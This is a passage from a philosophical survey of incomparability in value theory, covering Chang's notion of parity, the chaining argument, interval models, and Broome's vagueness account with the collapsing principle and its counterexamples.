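The rule does not determine which maximal option to take, and a person who follows it through a series of choices may end up worse off than she needed to be. Some philosophers reject both rules and hold that people may sometimes choose an option that is good enough, even when a better one is available.

### Is "not worse" enough to justify a choice?

Chang's view, which she calls comparativism, is that a choice is justified by a positive relation between the options, such as one being better than the other. If no such relation holds, no choice between them can be justified. She thinks the fact that nothing is better than an option cannot justify choosing it.

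Chang argues for this by contrasting practical reason with the law. The law has a limited jurisdiction, and whatever falls outside it, such as brushing one's teeth, is legal by default. But every intentional action falls within the jurisdiction of practical reason, so an action cannot be justified just because practical reason does not forbid it. She believes that Sen's rule and Raz's view both depend on treating practical reason like the law.

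According to Chang, a person choosing between equally good options has sufficient reason for either and can "pick" one because of what favours it. If the options are incomparable, the person can only "plump" for one, which means choosing it without any reason. Chang thinks people do not plump in hard cases. Someone who chooses law over novel-writing may do so because she needs the money, and she seems to be exercising her reason as fully as she ever does. If such choices were plumping, many of the most important decisions in life would lie outside rational agency. Chang concludes that hard cases are not cases of incomparability.

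Raz would deny that plumping is the only possibility. In his view, incomparable options are "eligible", meaning that there is sufficient reason to choose any of them. Times Higher Education's *Charity or char* describes someone who, after a modest pay rise, could either give more to charity or hire a cleaner. There are clear reasons for each, but they are too different to rank. Reasoning can only show that both options are eligible, and the person must then decide. Chang accepts that hard choices would be exercises of rational agency if Raz were right.

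Raz's view also seems less like justification by default than Chang suggests. Hiring a cleaner is eligible because there are reasons to do it, not only because no decisive reason counts against it. Those reasons remain even if hiring a cleaner can't be compared with giving to charity. If an option's merits are enough to justify picking it from a tie, it is not obvious why they should carry no weight when the options are incomparable.

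Chang replies that Raz treats incomparable options just like equally good ones, when the two should differ in practice. They do differ, because a small bonus breaks a tie between equally good options but may leave two incomparable options both eligible.

Raz has a harder time explaining how a person gets from two eligible options to one. He says that we do what we want, and that someone who wants a banana more than a pear would be irrational to take the pear. Chang asks what the want contributes. Raz argued at length that wants are not reasons, so he can hardly treat them as reasons only here. If the reason is the banana's creaminess, that was already counted when both fruits were found eligible. Chang also considers reading the want as something like an intention, which it would be irrational to go against without cause. That would explain why people stick to a choice, but not what makes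 it the right one to start with. Raz could accept this, since he thinks neither fruit was the right one.

Andersson and Herlitz suggest a compromise in which maximality may be enough to justify some choices but not others. They do not say which choices it would justify, and they think the question needs more work.

### Near neighbours that compare easily

Another objection does not depend on any theory of rational choice. A design career with dull clients, miserable pay and no free time is clearly worse than the banking job. It could be improved a little at a time until it becomes the design career in the original example, which is neither better nor worse than banking. If those two careers are incomparable, some slight improvement along the way must have turned a career that could easily be compared with banking into one that can't be compared with it at all. It seems odd that a small pay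 rise could do that. Chang used this oddity to argue for parity, though several philosophers have disputed her "chaining argument".

An incomparabilist can point out that some simple orderings behave this way. Suppose one job is better than another if and only if it is at least as good in both pay and free time, and better in one of them. A design job that pays less than banking and leaves the same ten hours a week free is then worse than banking. If the design job left eleven hours free, neither job would be better, and they would not be equal either. An extra free hour can therefore make two comparable jobs incomparable without any contradiction.

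But nobody would judge careers by such a rule, because it implies that a job with one extra free hour and almost no pay is not worse than a good job. Any sensible standard lets a large advantage in one respect outweigh a small disadvantage in another. Anderson's second condition allows for this, since it lets very different goods be compared when the difference between them is gross. But it does not explain why comparison should fail completely when the difference is smaller, since the same standard and considerations still apply.

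Incomparabilists can reduce how often the problem arises by holding that the gaps are wide. In *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis on how judges reason, Grant (2014) argues that incommensurability creates a "range of reasonableness" in which either decision is reasonable but also in a sense arbitrary. The range can be so wide that even a large improvement to one option does not make it uniquely correct. Slightly different versions of two options will then usually all fall within the range. But the range still has an edge, and just outside it the options are easy to compare. Other views that accept a zone where neither career is better also have an edge, but the size of the change at the edge is peculiar to incomparability. On one side banking is better than design, and on the other the two stand in no positive relation at all.

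## Could they be comparable but on a par?

Chang agrees with Raz that none of the three standard relations holds in a hard case, but she thinks the options may still be comparable, because they may be on a par.

This sounds like a contradiction to many philosophers, because they take "comparable" to mean "better, worse or equally good". Chang replies by imagining people who recognise only two relations, "better" and "worse". They would call two equally good things incomparable, and everyone else would say they had overlooked a relation. That criticism makes sense only if our idea of comparability is more than a list of relations. The number of positive relations is then open to argument.

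Chang argues for a fourth relation by elimination. She argues first that in some hard cases none of the three standard relations holds, then that the options in some of these cases are still comparable, and finally that vagueness does not explain the cases. The last step is an argument against Broome, who reads the gaps as vagueness.

### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

For the first step, Chang relies on the small-improvement argument, and she also gives a version that does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Imagine a series of banking careers whose salaries rise by 50 cents at a time, from one that is clearly worse than a career in design to one that is clearly better. Suppose that, with careers this different, adding a dollar can never turn the worse one into the better one. Then at least one banking career in the series must be neither better nor worse than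 design. It cannot be equally good either. If it were, 50 cents less would make it worse than design and 50 cents more would make it better, so a dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

The second step is the chaining argument. Chang's example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity, on the assumption that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Imagine a sculptor just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect of creativity. Then imagine another who is slightly worse again, and so on down to "Talentlessi", a very bad sculptor. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. The argument then climbs back up the chain. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

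1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi.
3. A chain of possible sculptors runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only by a small change in one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with the next.
5. Therefore, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
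6. Therefore, a positive relation other than the three standard ones holds between them.

Line 1 comes from the small-improvement argument, and line 5 follows from applying line 4 once for each link in the chain. Line 4 rests on what Chang calls the "Small Unidimensional Difference Principle". Under this principle, when two things are very different in kind but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.

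The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, it would not need a chain, since Talentlessi is comparable with both Mozart and Michelangelo. But incomparabilists can reasonably reject that assumption, because a dreadful career may be worse than both banking and design even if those two are incomparable.

Chang supports the principle by arguing that a loss of comparability would remove the difference in value between two things altogether. Comparable things always have such a difference, even if its size is zero because they are equally good. It is hard to see how making a sculptor very slightly more original could remove the difference between him and Mozart.

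### Chains that do not work

The step principle is false in some cases, as Chang accepts. It fails under any rule like the earlier one, which ranks one job above another only if the first is at least as good in both pay and free time. Chang's example is the view, held by many economists, that one person's well-being can't be compared with another's. On this view, one situation is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

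Chang therefore limits the principle to comparisons in which an advantage in one respect can make up for a disadvantage in another. People seem to compare careers this way, balancing a high salary against pleasant colleagues. Where such balancing is impossible, she leaves room for real incomparability. She thinks we have to decide case by case which kind of comparison we face.

A chain can also fail because a series of small changes introduces something new. Suppose we try to make a legal career clearly better than one in hang gliding by raising the lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter to how good the career is, so the steps no longer differ only in salary. Chang suggests either giving the earlier careers in the chain a lesser amount of the new benefit, or improving the legal career only a little and making the hang-gliding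 career worse until the comparison is clear. She needs only one working chain to show that parity is possible, and she thinks the chain of sculptors works.

### Is the chaining argument a sorites?

A sorites is an argument that repeats a small, seemingly harmless step until it reaches an absurd conclusion. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound cannot make a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. The argument fails because "rich" is vague. The chaining argument has the same form, and Elson argues that it may fail for the same reason.

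Chang anticipated this objection and points out that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so we can keep adding one forever without leaving the natural numbers. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable in the way that people can be more or less rich, though she does not treat this as decisive. Her main defence is that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative". If all three relations definitely fail, she reasons, it could be indeterminate whether the two artists are comparable only if there were a fourth relation, which is what she wants to prove.

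Elson replies that the relevant vagueness is further down the chain, where it is unclear whether a sculptor is worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. An incomparabilist can therefore agree that Michelangelo is not a borderline case and say that he is definitely incomparable with Mozart. On this view the step principle is false, but it would still seem true, just as it seems true that a single pound cannot make anyone rich.

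An incomparabilist could instead say that the boundary is sharp, so that one particular improvement makes a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. The step principle contradicts this view. Elson concludes that the chain is therefore unnecessary, because anyone who could establish the principle would already have refuted the view.

Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, answers that "comparable" cannot be vague unless at least one of the relations that make things comparable is vague. That seems right, but Elson's incomparabilist can agree. It is vague whether sculptors near the boundary are comparable with Mozart because it is vague whether they are less creative than he is. This implies nothing about Michelangelo, who is well past the boundary.

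Elson's objection shows that the plausibility of the step principle is weak evidence for it, since the principle would be just as plausible if "comparable" were vague. Incomparabilists can therefore still hold that comparison sometimes fails, though they have to explain why it would fail altogether as a sculptor gets better. Elson does not claim to have shown that parity does not exist, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. We know that the argument about the rich man goes wrong because its conclusion is obviously false, but it is not obviously false that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

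### Does the step principle assume what it should prove?

Henrik Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability* (2016), argues that the step principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. As Chang reports his reasoning, any difference can be broken down into small differences in one respect. If no such difference can destroy comparability, then two things that can be linked to an easy comparison will always be comparable.

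Chang replies that incomparable things also differ in ways that matter, and that these differences presumably break down into small steps too, so talk of small steps does not presuppose comparability. She adds that she never claimed the principle holds everywhere, only in the cases she has in mind, and she asks readers to consider such cases for themselves. This answers the charge that the principle rules out all incomparability, but it also weakens the argument, because someone who thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will probably not agree that the principle holds in that case.

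Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, tries to identify what the small steps change. He scores careers on salary and working environment. Career A has a salary of 10 and an environment of 5, career B has 5 and 10, and career C has 1 and 5. C is plainly worse than B because it is worse in both respects. If we raise C's salary one point at a time, we eventually reach A. But once the salary passes 5, the career is better than B in one respect and worse in the other, so we have to weigh salary against environment for the first time. We can't infer from the easy comparison at the start whether such weighing is possible.

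Chang's restriction deals with this example, since it requires balancing from the start. We could begin instead with a career that pays slightly more than B and has a much worse environment. Boot replies that if the extra pay is only a few cents, we ignore it and compare the environments alone. We have to weigh pay against environment only once the extra pay is too large to ignore. Two options are comparable when one difference is negligible, but he calls it a fallacy to infer from this that they are comparable when both differences matter.

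This is convincing for a few cents but less so for larger sums. An extra $2,000 a year is worth having, but most people would think it too little to make up for miserable colleagues and no free time. Boot suggests that even a significant advantage may seem small next to a much larger one. But that already compares the two advantages, so some balancing of salary against environment seems possible, at least when the advantages are very unequal.

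Boot also has an argument that applies in these cases. At the start of the chain, choosing the much worse career would be irrational. At the end, choosing either A or B is rational, although they are not equally good. Raz and others take this freedom as a sign of incomparability. If they are right, the small steps do make a difference that matters, and the step principle is false.

Chang would say that the freedom to choose either career is equally compatible with parity. Boot accepts that each side can accuse the other of assuming its own conclusion, but he thinks the burden of proof is on Chang because she is proposing a new relation. He is right that the chaining argument will not persuade a committed incomparabilist. It is mainly useful to someone who already thinks the careers must be comparable somehow, because it shows what they would have to give up to deny that they are.

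### A difference that favours neither side

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that there is some fourth relation. Chang's positive account of that relation starts from differences in value. In her 1997 *Introduction*, quoted in Carlson's *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* (2007), she says that these differences can have a size and can also be "biased", meaning that they favour one side. Two things are on a par when the difference between them has some size but favours neither.

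| Relation between two options | Size of the difference in value | Which option it favours |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | More than zero | The better one |
| Equally good | Zero | Neither |
| On a par | More than zero | Neither |
| Incomparable | No difference at all, not even zero | Does not apply |

Chang compares the idea with distance to show that it is familiar. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, and this does not rank either city above the other. We can also ask how much the travel times of two routes to London differ without asking which route is faster.

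Carlson objects that neither analogy helps. If two routes take different times, one is faster, so the difference favours one side. The distance between two cities favours neither, but it belongs to the pair, whereas value is supposed to belong to each option. Chang could reply that options on a par differ in the quality of their value, not its quantity. But Carlson thinks that if such options cannot be ranked by quantity, this sounds more like incomparability than a new way of comparing them.

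Chang's later examples are better. She asks whether an orangey-red patch must be more red, less red or exactly as red as a purplish-red one, and whether a bicycle must be more or less bulky than a wooden wall stud. Both patches are red, and they clearly differ in redness by an amount that could be larger or smaller, but neither seems redder. This is at least a possible model of a difference that has a size but favours neither item. Chang acknowledges that such examples are controversial. Someone who explains hard cases by vagueness will also say that "redder" is vague.

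More recently, she has described options on a par as very different in quality but "in the same neighborhood" of goodness. This fits the way people talk about two good careers, and it explains why a brilliant career and a wretched one are not on a par. But it leaves open how close two options must be to count as on a par.

Parity also differs from what Parfit meant when he called options roughly comparable. As Chang understands him, "better", "worse" and "equally good" each have a precise and a rough version, so any two comparable things stand in one of six relations. Chang does not think that parity is rough equality, and roughness plays no part in her account.

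Chang and Carlson agree on three logical properties of parity. If one thing is on a par with another, the second is on a par with the first. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity is also not transitive, since design may be on a par with both banking jobs even though one banking job is better than the other.

### Do we need a fourth relation?

Some philosophers accept most of what Chang says about hard cases but think that the familiar relations can describe them. One is Joshua Gert, whose *Value and Parity* (2004) is discussed at length in Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005). Gert defines value relations by which choices would be mistakes, so that one option is better than another if it would be a mistake not to choose it. In the cases that Chang calls parity, neither choice is a mistake, and this may remain true after one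 option is slightly improved.

Chang replies that this definition does not get rid of parity. If we can define "better" and "on a par" in the same terms, parity is no less real than betterness, just as defining red by the wavelength of light does not make it less of a colour than blue. Defining parity as being comparable but not better, worse or equally good would not help either, because we could also define "better" as being comparable but not worse, equally good or on a par. She also points out that Gert's definition fits incomparable options, since it may not be a mistake to choose either of them, even after a small improvement to one.

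Nien-he Hsieh proposed a different way to do without parity. As Chang describes his view, values can be "clumpy", and two things are equally good when they belong to the same clump. University grades work somewhat like this, since two essays that both get a B count as equal even if one is slightly better. Banking and design could then be equally good because they belong to the same clump, and a bonus might not move banking into a higher one.

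Hsieh's view faces the same difficulty as giving up transitivity to save completeness. Design would be exactly as good as both banking jobs, although one of them is better than the other. Chang considers the reply that the comparisons differ in precision: the two banking jobs differ on a fine scale, while banking and design are equal on a coarse one. She objects that we often draw conclusions from comparisons of different precision. We can compare Mozart with Salieri, another composer, more finely than we can compare either with the sculptor Talentlessi. But if Mozart is more creative than Salieri, and Salieri is more creative than Talentlessi, then Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi. Hsieh needs to explain why that inference is acceptable when the one about the bonus is not. He could perhaps allow inferences from "better" and forbid those from "equally good", but then his "equally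 good" would work much like "on a par".

### Giving each option a range of values

Standard utility theory gives each option a single number, so it leaves no room for parity, just like the careers adviser's scores. Gert suggested giving each option a range of numbers instead, representing how strongly a person could rationally prefer it. On his rule, one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. If the ranges overlap, none of the three standard relations holds.

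Chang shows that this does not work, although it seems to suit hard cases. The first problem is that everything has the same range as itself, so by Gert's rule nothing would be as good as itself. Gert suggested in correspondence that perhaps an item need not be as good as itself. Chang replied that the same problem arises for an item and its exact twin.

The other problem is that Gert's rule cannot represent a gap that remains after a small improvement to either option. Suppose banking without the bonus has a range from 5 to 9 and design has one from 4 to 8. The ranges overlap, so neither career is better. Banking with the bonus is better than banking without it, so its whole range must be above 9. That puts it above the whole range for design too, so the bonus makes banking the better career. The same thing happens with any two overlapping ranges if we improve the option whose range reaches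 higher.

Chang then asks whether any other rule for comparing ranges would do better. She assumes, among other things, that "better than" is transitive, that only identical ranges make two options equally good, and that you can improve either of two options on a par without making it better than the other. Only one of 46 possible rules satisfies all her assumptions. She calls it the Pareto Interval Rule.

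| How the two ranges lie | Gert's rule | Pareto Interval Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One is entirely above the other | The higher option is better | The higher option is better |
| They overlap, and one is at least as high at both ends and higher at one | None of the three standard relations holds | The higher option is better |
| They are identical | None of the three standard relations holds | Equally good |
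| One extends beyond the other at both ends | None of the three standard relations holds | On a par |

This rule can account for the bonus. If banking has a range from 3 to 9 and design from 5 to 7, they are on a par. A bonus that raises banking's range to 4 to 10 makes banking better than before, but still on a par with design.

But the rule allows parity only when one option has a wider range than the other, and there is no obvious reason why every hard case should be like that. In Chang's own objection, apple, orange and pineapple juice are all on a par in taste. By the rule, their ranges must fit inside one another, for example 0 to 10 for apple, 2 to 8 for orange and 4 to 6 for pineapple. Anything better than both apple and pineapple must then reach at least 4 at the bottom and 10 at the top, which makes it better than orange as well. Yet a mixture of apple and pineapple might taste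 better than either alone without tasting better than orange. If that is possible for each of the three mixtures, no assignment of ranges can represent how the drinks compare.

The reason is that a range has only two ends, so the rule in effect ranks everything on two scales, while the three juices and their mixtures need at least three. The result shows that adding a margin of uncertainty to an ordinary score does not capture the gaps, but it is not evidence for parity over incomparability because, as Chang notes, incomparable options could follow the same pattern.

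*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) proposes getting more scales by using a separate number for each dimension of value. On this account, two things are on a par when each is better than the other in some respects. That condition is too easy to meet. A bad sculptor who surpassed Mozart in one minor respect of creativity would be on a par with him, although Mozart would obviously be more creative overall. To avoid this, the account would need to weight the dimensions, and hard cases are hard largely because nobody can say exactly how much each dimension matters.

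### Defining parity by "better than"

Carlson's own definition of parity uses no numbers, only the relation "better than". He does not argue that parity exists, only that it can be defined this way if it does. He first defines a relation he calls "almost better than". One thing is almost better than another if it is not better, but either everything better than the first is also better than the second, or everything worse than the second is also worse than the first.

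Two things are then on a par if neither is better and there is a third thing that is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one while the other is almost better than it. In the career example, we could keep improving the banking job until any further improvement, however small, would make it better than design. The improved job is better than the original banking job and almost better than design, so the original job and design are on a par.

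The definition assumes there are smallest steps between options. If there are none, Carlson groups options that are very close in value and applies the definition to the groups. He then shows that his relation has the logical properties Chang wants.

But to show that options related in this way are comparable, Carlson needs the chaining argument. The improved banking job is only a tiny step below one that is better than design, so by the step principle it must be comparable with design too. The same reasoning then applies to each slightly worse banking job below it. Someone who rejects the principle can accept all of Carlson's judgements about which careers are better than others and still call banking and design incomparable. So Chang and the incomparabilists may agree about when one option is better than another, and disagree only about whether a further relation holds in the gaps.

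Boot argues that this disagreement makes no difference to someone who has to choose. Whether two options are on a par or incomparable in Raz's sense, it is rational to choose either and wrong to treat them as interchangeable. Chang thinks there is a difference, because a person can commit herself to one of two options on a par and so give herself a new reason to choose it. But Raz also leaves the final decision to the will, and Boot sees no reason to think that a choice made this way is less arbitrary when the options are on a par than when they are incomparable.

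## Could the gap be nothing more than vagueness?

If Broome is right that a gap is only a borderline case of the vague word "better", we need neither incomparability nor a fourth relation to explain it.

Broome first argued for this in 1997 and revised the argument in his 2022 chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume. He starts with colours because he thinks many comparatives have gaps, and that "better" is special only in its connection with what people ought to do.

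### Colours between purple and red

If we compare a reddish orange, A, with colours ranging from bluish purple to pure red, pure red is definitely redder than A and bluish purple is definitely not. For some colours in between, it is unclear whether they are redder than A, and looking harder would not help.

Broome describes such cases with supervaluation. On this theory, a vague expression has many sharpenings, or admissible ways of making it precise. One sharpening of "redder than A" puts the boundary at one colour in the middle of the range, and another puts it slightly higher. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither if the sharpenings disagree.

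This means that a statement containing "or" can be definitely true even if none of its alternatives is. Every sharpening puts a given colour on one side of the boundary or the other, so it is definitely true that the colour either is or is not redder than A. Similarly, it could be definitely true that one of two careers is better or they are equally good, without it being definite which. On the ignorance view, by contrast, one particular relation holds and we cannot find out which.

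"Redder than A" and "less red than A" each have a boundary, and each boundary has its own borderline cases. Broome points out that the two sets of borderline cases may match exactly, partly overlap or not overlap at all. The table illustrates this with nine colours, numbered from 1 (bluish purple) to 9 (pure red).

| Configuration | Borderline cases of "redder than A" | Borderline cases of "less red than A" | Definitely neither redder nor less red |
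|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | None |
| Overlapping | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | None |
| Non-overlapping | 7 and 8 | 2 and 3 | 4 to 6 |

With matching or overlapping borderlines, every colour that is not definitely redder or less red than A is a borderline case of at least one of the two relations. Broome calls this soft incommensurateness, and it is simply vagueness. If the borderlines do not overlap, colours 4 to 6 are definitely neither redder nor less red than A. They cannot all be exactly as red as A, because 6 is redder than 5 and 5 is redder than 4. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness: it is definite that neither of two things is redder and definite that they are not equally red. Incomparability and parity are both hard in this sense, so an argument against hard incommensurateness counts against both Raz and Chang.

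### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle. It applies to any comparative of the form "more F than", including "redder than" and "better than":

*If X is definitely not more F than Y, then either Y is definitely more F than X, or Y is definitely not more F than X.*

In other words, if the comparison definitely fails in one direction, it cannot be vague in the other. Colour 6 in the overlapping row shows why this is attractive. A is definitely not redder than colour 6, but it is unclear whether colour 6 is redder than A. Colour 6 therefore seems to be ahead of A in redness, and Broome thought that this should make it definitely redder. If so, colour 6 is not a borderline case, and no row can overlap in this way.

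The principle also excludes a hard zone, provided that the zone has vague edges. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), sets out the derivation with a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary. Adapted to the design career, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that banking careers with salaries from $100,000 to $150,000 are all definitely neither better nor worse than design, and definitely not equally good.
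2. Suppose also that the zone has a vague edge, so that it is unclear whether a banking career paying $151,000 is better than design or still in the zone.
3. Design is definitely not better than the $150,000 career, and the $151,000 career is better than that one. So design is definitely not better than the $151,000 career.
4. By the collapsing principle, the $151,000 career is therefore either definitely better than design or definitely not better.
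5. This contradicts line 2, which made it unclear.

The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the zone, so anyone who accepts the principle must say either that the zone has perfectly sharp edges or that it doesn't exist. If the edges were sharp, a single extra dollar would take a career from definitely not better than design to definitely better, which is hard to believe of a word like "better". Broome concluded that there is no hard zone and all gaps are cases of vagueness.

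The derivation applies whether the careers in the zone are incomparable or on a par, because line 1 requires only that the three standard relations definitely fail. Chang's chaining argument therefore does not help her resist it, and the derivation's success depends entirely on the collapsing principle.

### Counterexamples

Critics have attacked the collapsing principle with comparisons that are vague in one direction only. Carlson called the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Rabinowicz retells one of Carlson's examples in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009). Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has rhetorical skills that Beth lacks. Such skills certainly do not make anyone a worse philosopher, but it may be vague whether they make anyone a better one. If so, Beth is definitely not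 better than Alf, but it is vague whether Alf is better than Beth, which the principle implies cannot happen.

Broome replied that it could not be vague whether a feature contributes to something's value. But his only reason seems to have been that the collapsing principle rules out such vagueness, and that principle was itself in dispute.

In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014), Elson gives an example in which it is clear what matters. He imagines that he prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, and cares only whether a country is large, not how large it is. China, France and Ireland are otherwise equally good destinations for him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case.

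Ireland is definitely not better than France, since it has no advantage. But it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland, since France may count as large. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. The only advantage France could have is being large, so it must definitely be large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, so France must definitely not be large. The principle therefore leads to a contradiction, given only the assumption that France is a borderline case of a large country.

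Supervaluation shows the mistake. If a sharpening counts France as large, France is exactly as good as China and better than Ireland. If it doesn't, France is exactly as good as Ireland and worse than China. So France is at least as good as Ireland on every sharpening, but better only on some.

Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that there is a contradiction. Perhaps a borderline large country can be definitely better than one that is not large. Then France could be better than Ireland and worse than China without being both large and not large. Broome, who now sides with Elson, replies that the example excludes this because Elson regards all countries that are not large as equally good. On any sharpening that puts France among them, France is no better than Ireland. Broome's reply seems right, because Elson may choose the preferences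 in his own example.

The disagreement matters less than it might seem, since Gustafsson also thinks the principle is implausible. In his example, two prospective cavaliers are alike except that one definitely has a full head of hair and it is vague whether the other is bald. Baldness counts against a cavalier, so the balding man is surely not better than his rival, but it should be unclear whether he is worse. As in Elson's case, it is clear which feature matters and unclear only whether someone has it, so Broome's reply to Carlson does not apply.

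Cristian Constantinescu suggested saving the principle by applying it only where it is clear which features matter. That deals with the case of Alf and Beth but not with the case of France. Elson adds that one can build a similar case from almost any borderline case. For example, one group contains ten tall men, and another contains ten tall men and one borderline tall man. The first group definitely does not contain more tall men than the second, but it is unclear whether the second contains more than the first. Gustafsson objects that "contains more tall men than" is not the comparative of any adjective, so the principle never applied to it. He then offers a version with "more populous than", in which one country has ten million inhabitants and another has ten million plus someone who lives on the border. He sees this version as further evidence that the principle is implausible, but not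 as an outright contradiction.

Henrik Andersson's *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends the principle against most of the objections made by then, but concludes that the debate will end in stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for it. In his 2022 chapter, Broome himself now accepts that Elson's counterexample is sound and that the principle is not true in every case. He still thinks the principle may hold in common cases, because Elson's example depends on a contrived preference, and he treats the principle as some evidence against a hard zone. But the balding cavalier example is not particularly contrived. A one-sided comparison can arise whenever a feature matters to how good something is and it is vague whether the thing has that feature.

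### A weaker principle

In all these counterexamples, it is unclear whether one thing is better than the other or only equally good. On every sharpening, France is at least as good as Ireland and Alf is at least as good as Beth. None of them contains a hard zone. This suggests a weaker principle, which Carlson formulated in 2013 and Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, defend:

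*If X is definitely not more F than Y, then either Y is definitely at least as F as X, or Y is definitely not more F than X.*

The weaker principle is compatible with everything in Elson's example, but it still rules out a hard zone with vague edges. In the derivation above, it implies that the $151,000 career is either definitely at least as good as design or definitely not better. Line 2 contradicts both options, because it leaves open whether the career is better than design or still in the zone, where no career is at least as good as design.

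Herlitz and Andersson think the weaker principle can serve the same purpose as the original, but Broome and Carlson disagree. The original was attractive because being ahead in a comparison seemed enough to be definitely better. The counterexamples refute this, and Broome sees no independent reason to accept the weaker principle.

Rabinowicz had already described a case that would violate the weaker principle too. Many people think adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if her well-being is within a certain range. The worlds with and without her cannot be equally good at every level in the range, because a higher level would be better than a lower one. So on this view the two worlds are incommensurable. Suppose the top of the range is vague and the extra person's well-being falls there. Then the larger world is definitely not worse, but it is unclear whether it is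 better than the original world or incommensurable with it.

Someone who thinks all gaps are vagueness will reject this example because it assumes that some worlds are definitely incommensurable. But anyone who believes in a hard zone should expect such cases at its edge. The weaker principle rules them out without justification, so it cannot persuade people who think they exist.

Rabinowicz notes another limit of Broome's argument. If it works, it shows that no two options are definitely incommensurable, but not that one of the three standard relations definitely holds between them. For two careers, one of the relations might hold on some admissible sharpenings of "better" and none on others, which would make it vague whether the careers are incommensurable. To exclude this, Broome would need to show that every admissible sharpening ranks every pair.

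Rabinowicz also offers a model in which vagueness and incommensurability exist together. In his model, one thing is better than another if and only if we ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. Someone might be permitted to prefer banking to design, and equally permitted to prefer design to banking. Vagueness arises only when it is unclear whether a preference is permissible, as it might be for a banking career whose salary is close to the top of the zone. The careers in the middle can then be definitely on a par, while those near the edges are borderline cases.

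The model shows that a hard zone can have vague edges without contradiction, so anyone who thinks vagueness excludes such a zone needs a substantive argument. The model does not establish that real comparisons have a hard zone, because a critic could accept its structure and still deny that it is ever definitely permissible to prefer either of two careers.

### Getting closer to better

Broome's remaining case in the 2022 chapter relies on gradation, apart from an argument about people who choose repeatedly. As we move up through the colours in the gap, each is redder than the last and seems closer to being redder than A. Similarly, raising the salary of a banking career in the gap seems to bring it closer to being better than design, even though the raise does not settle the comparison.

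Vagueness can explain this through a principle that Broome calls greatervaluation. One thing is more F than another if it is F on every sharpening on which the other is, and on at least one more. In the matching row of the table, colour 6 is redder than A on every sharpening on which colour 5 is, and some sharpenings put the boundary between them. So 6 is "redder than A" to a greater degree than 5 is. Colours in a hard zone do not differ in this way, because none of them is redder than A on any sharpening. As we move up the range, the gradation would stop at the bottom of the hard zone and start again at the top.

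Broome acknowledges, after objections from Andersson and Chang, that greatervaluation is not a general truth either. Some definitely red colours are redder than others, and the vagueness of "red" cannot explain this difference, since they all count as red on every sharpening. Broome now uses the principle only to show how vagueness can produce degrees where nothing else does.

Broome describes this evidence against hard incommensurateness as inconclusive, and it is weaker than it first appears, because a believer in parity can also say that one career in the zone is closer to being better than design than another is. A banking career paying $140,000 needs a smaller pay rise to leave the zone than one paying $110,000. Rabinowicz's model gives a more exact parallel. Anyone who prefers the $110,000 career to design should also prefer the $140,000 career to design, but the reverse is not true,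 so more of the permissible preferences favour the better-paid job. Broome says that gradation from another source would require more assumptions and more theory. That is a reasonable objection on grounds of simplicity, but it does not show that the other readings lack gradation.

In a note to her 2022 chapter, Chang objects that Broome assumes we can always line up careers so that each is slightly closer than the last to being better than design. She gives two reasons why this may fail. The first, the Hegelian Proviso, is the problem that arose when a higher salary moved the lawyer into the upper class. The second, the Aristotelian Proviso, is that a small improvement to one part of a career may make the whole career worse, because a career's value depends on how its parts fit together. For example, a little more responsibility might spoil a job whose main attraction was its simplicity.

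Both provisos are plausible, but they only limit Broome's argument. Chang's own arguments for parity also use such series. She says that she needs only one that works, while Broome needs one for every hard case. That is true if Broome wants to show that every gap is a case of vagueness. But he can also use any suitable series that she has, and her argument for parity depends on those cases.

### Why suppose there is anything else?

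Elson thinks attention to the collapsing principle has distracted philosophers from a simpler argument. We already know that words like "better" are vague. If vagueness alone would produce something that looks just like a gap, those who believe in incomparability or parity have to explain why we should posit anything else.

He first argues that evaluative words are vague. A rich person who gives only £5 a month to charity is stingy, but a poor person who gives the same amount is not. If it is vague whether a merchant is rich, it must also be vague whether giving £5 a month makes her stingy. Otherwise there would be a definite fact about her stinginess without a definite fact about her wealth to support it.

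A vague word need not have a vague comparative. Chang points out that "long" is vague but "longer than" is not. According to Elson, "better than" is vague because we compare options in several respects at once and the "exchange rate" between those respects is vague. Nobody can say exactly how much pay makes up for a certain amount of boredom. Elson illustrates this with a formula that scores holidays by multiplying the score for price by a weight and adding the score for adventure.

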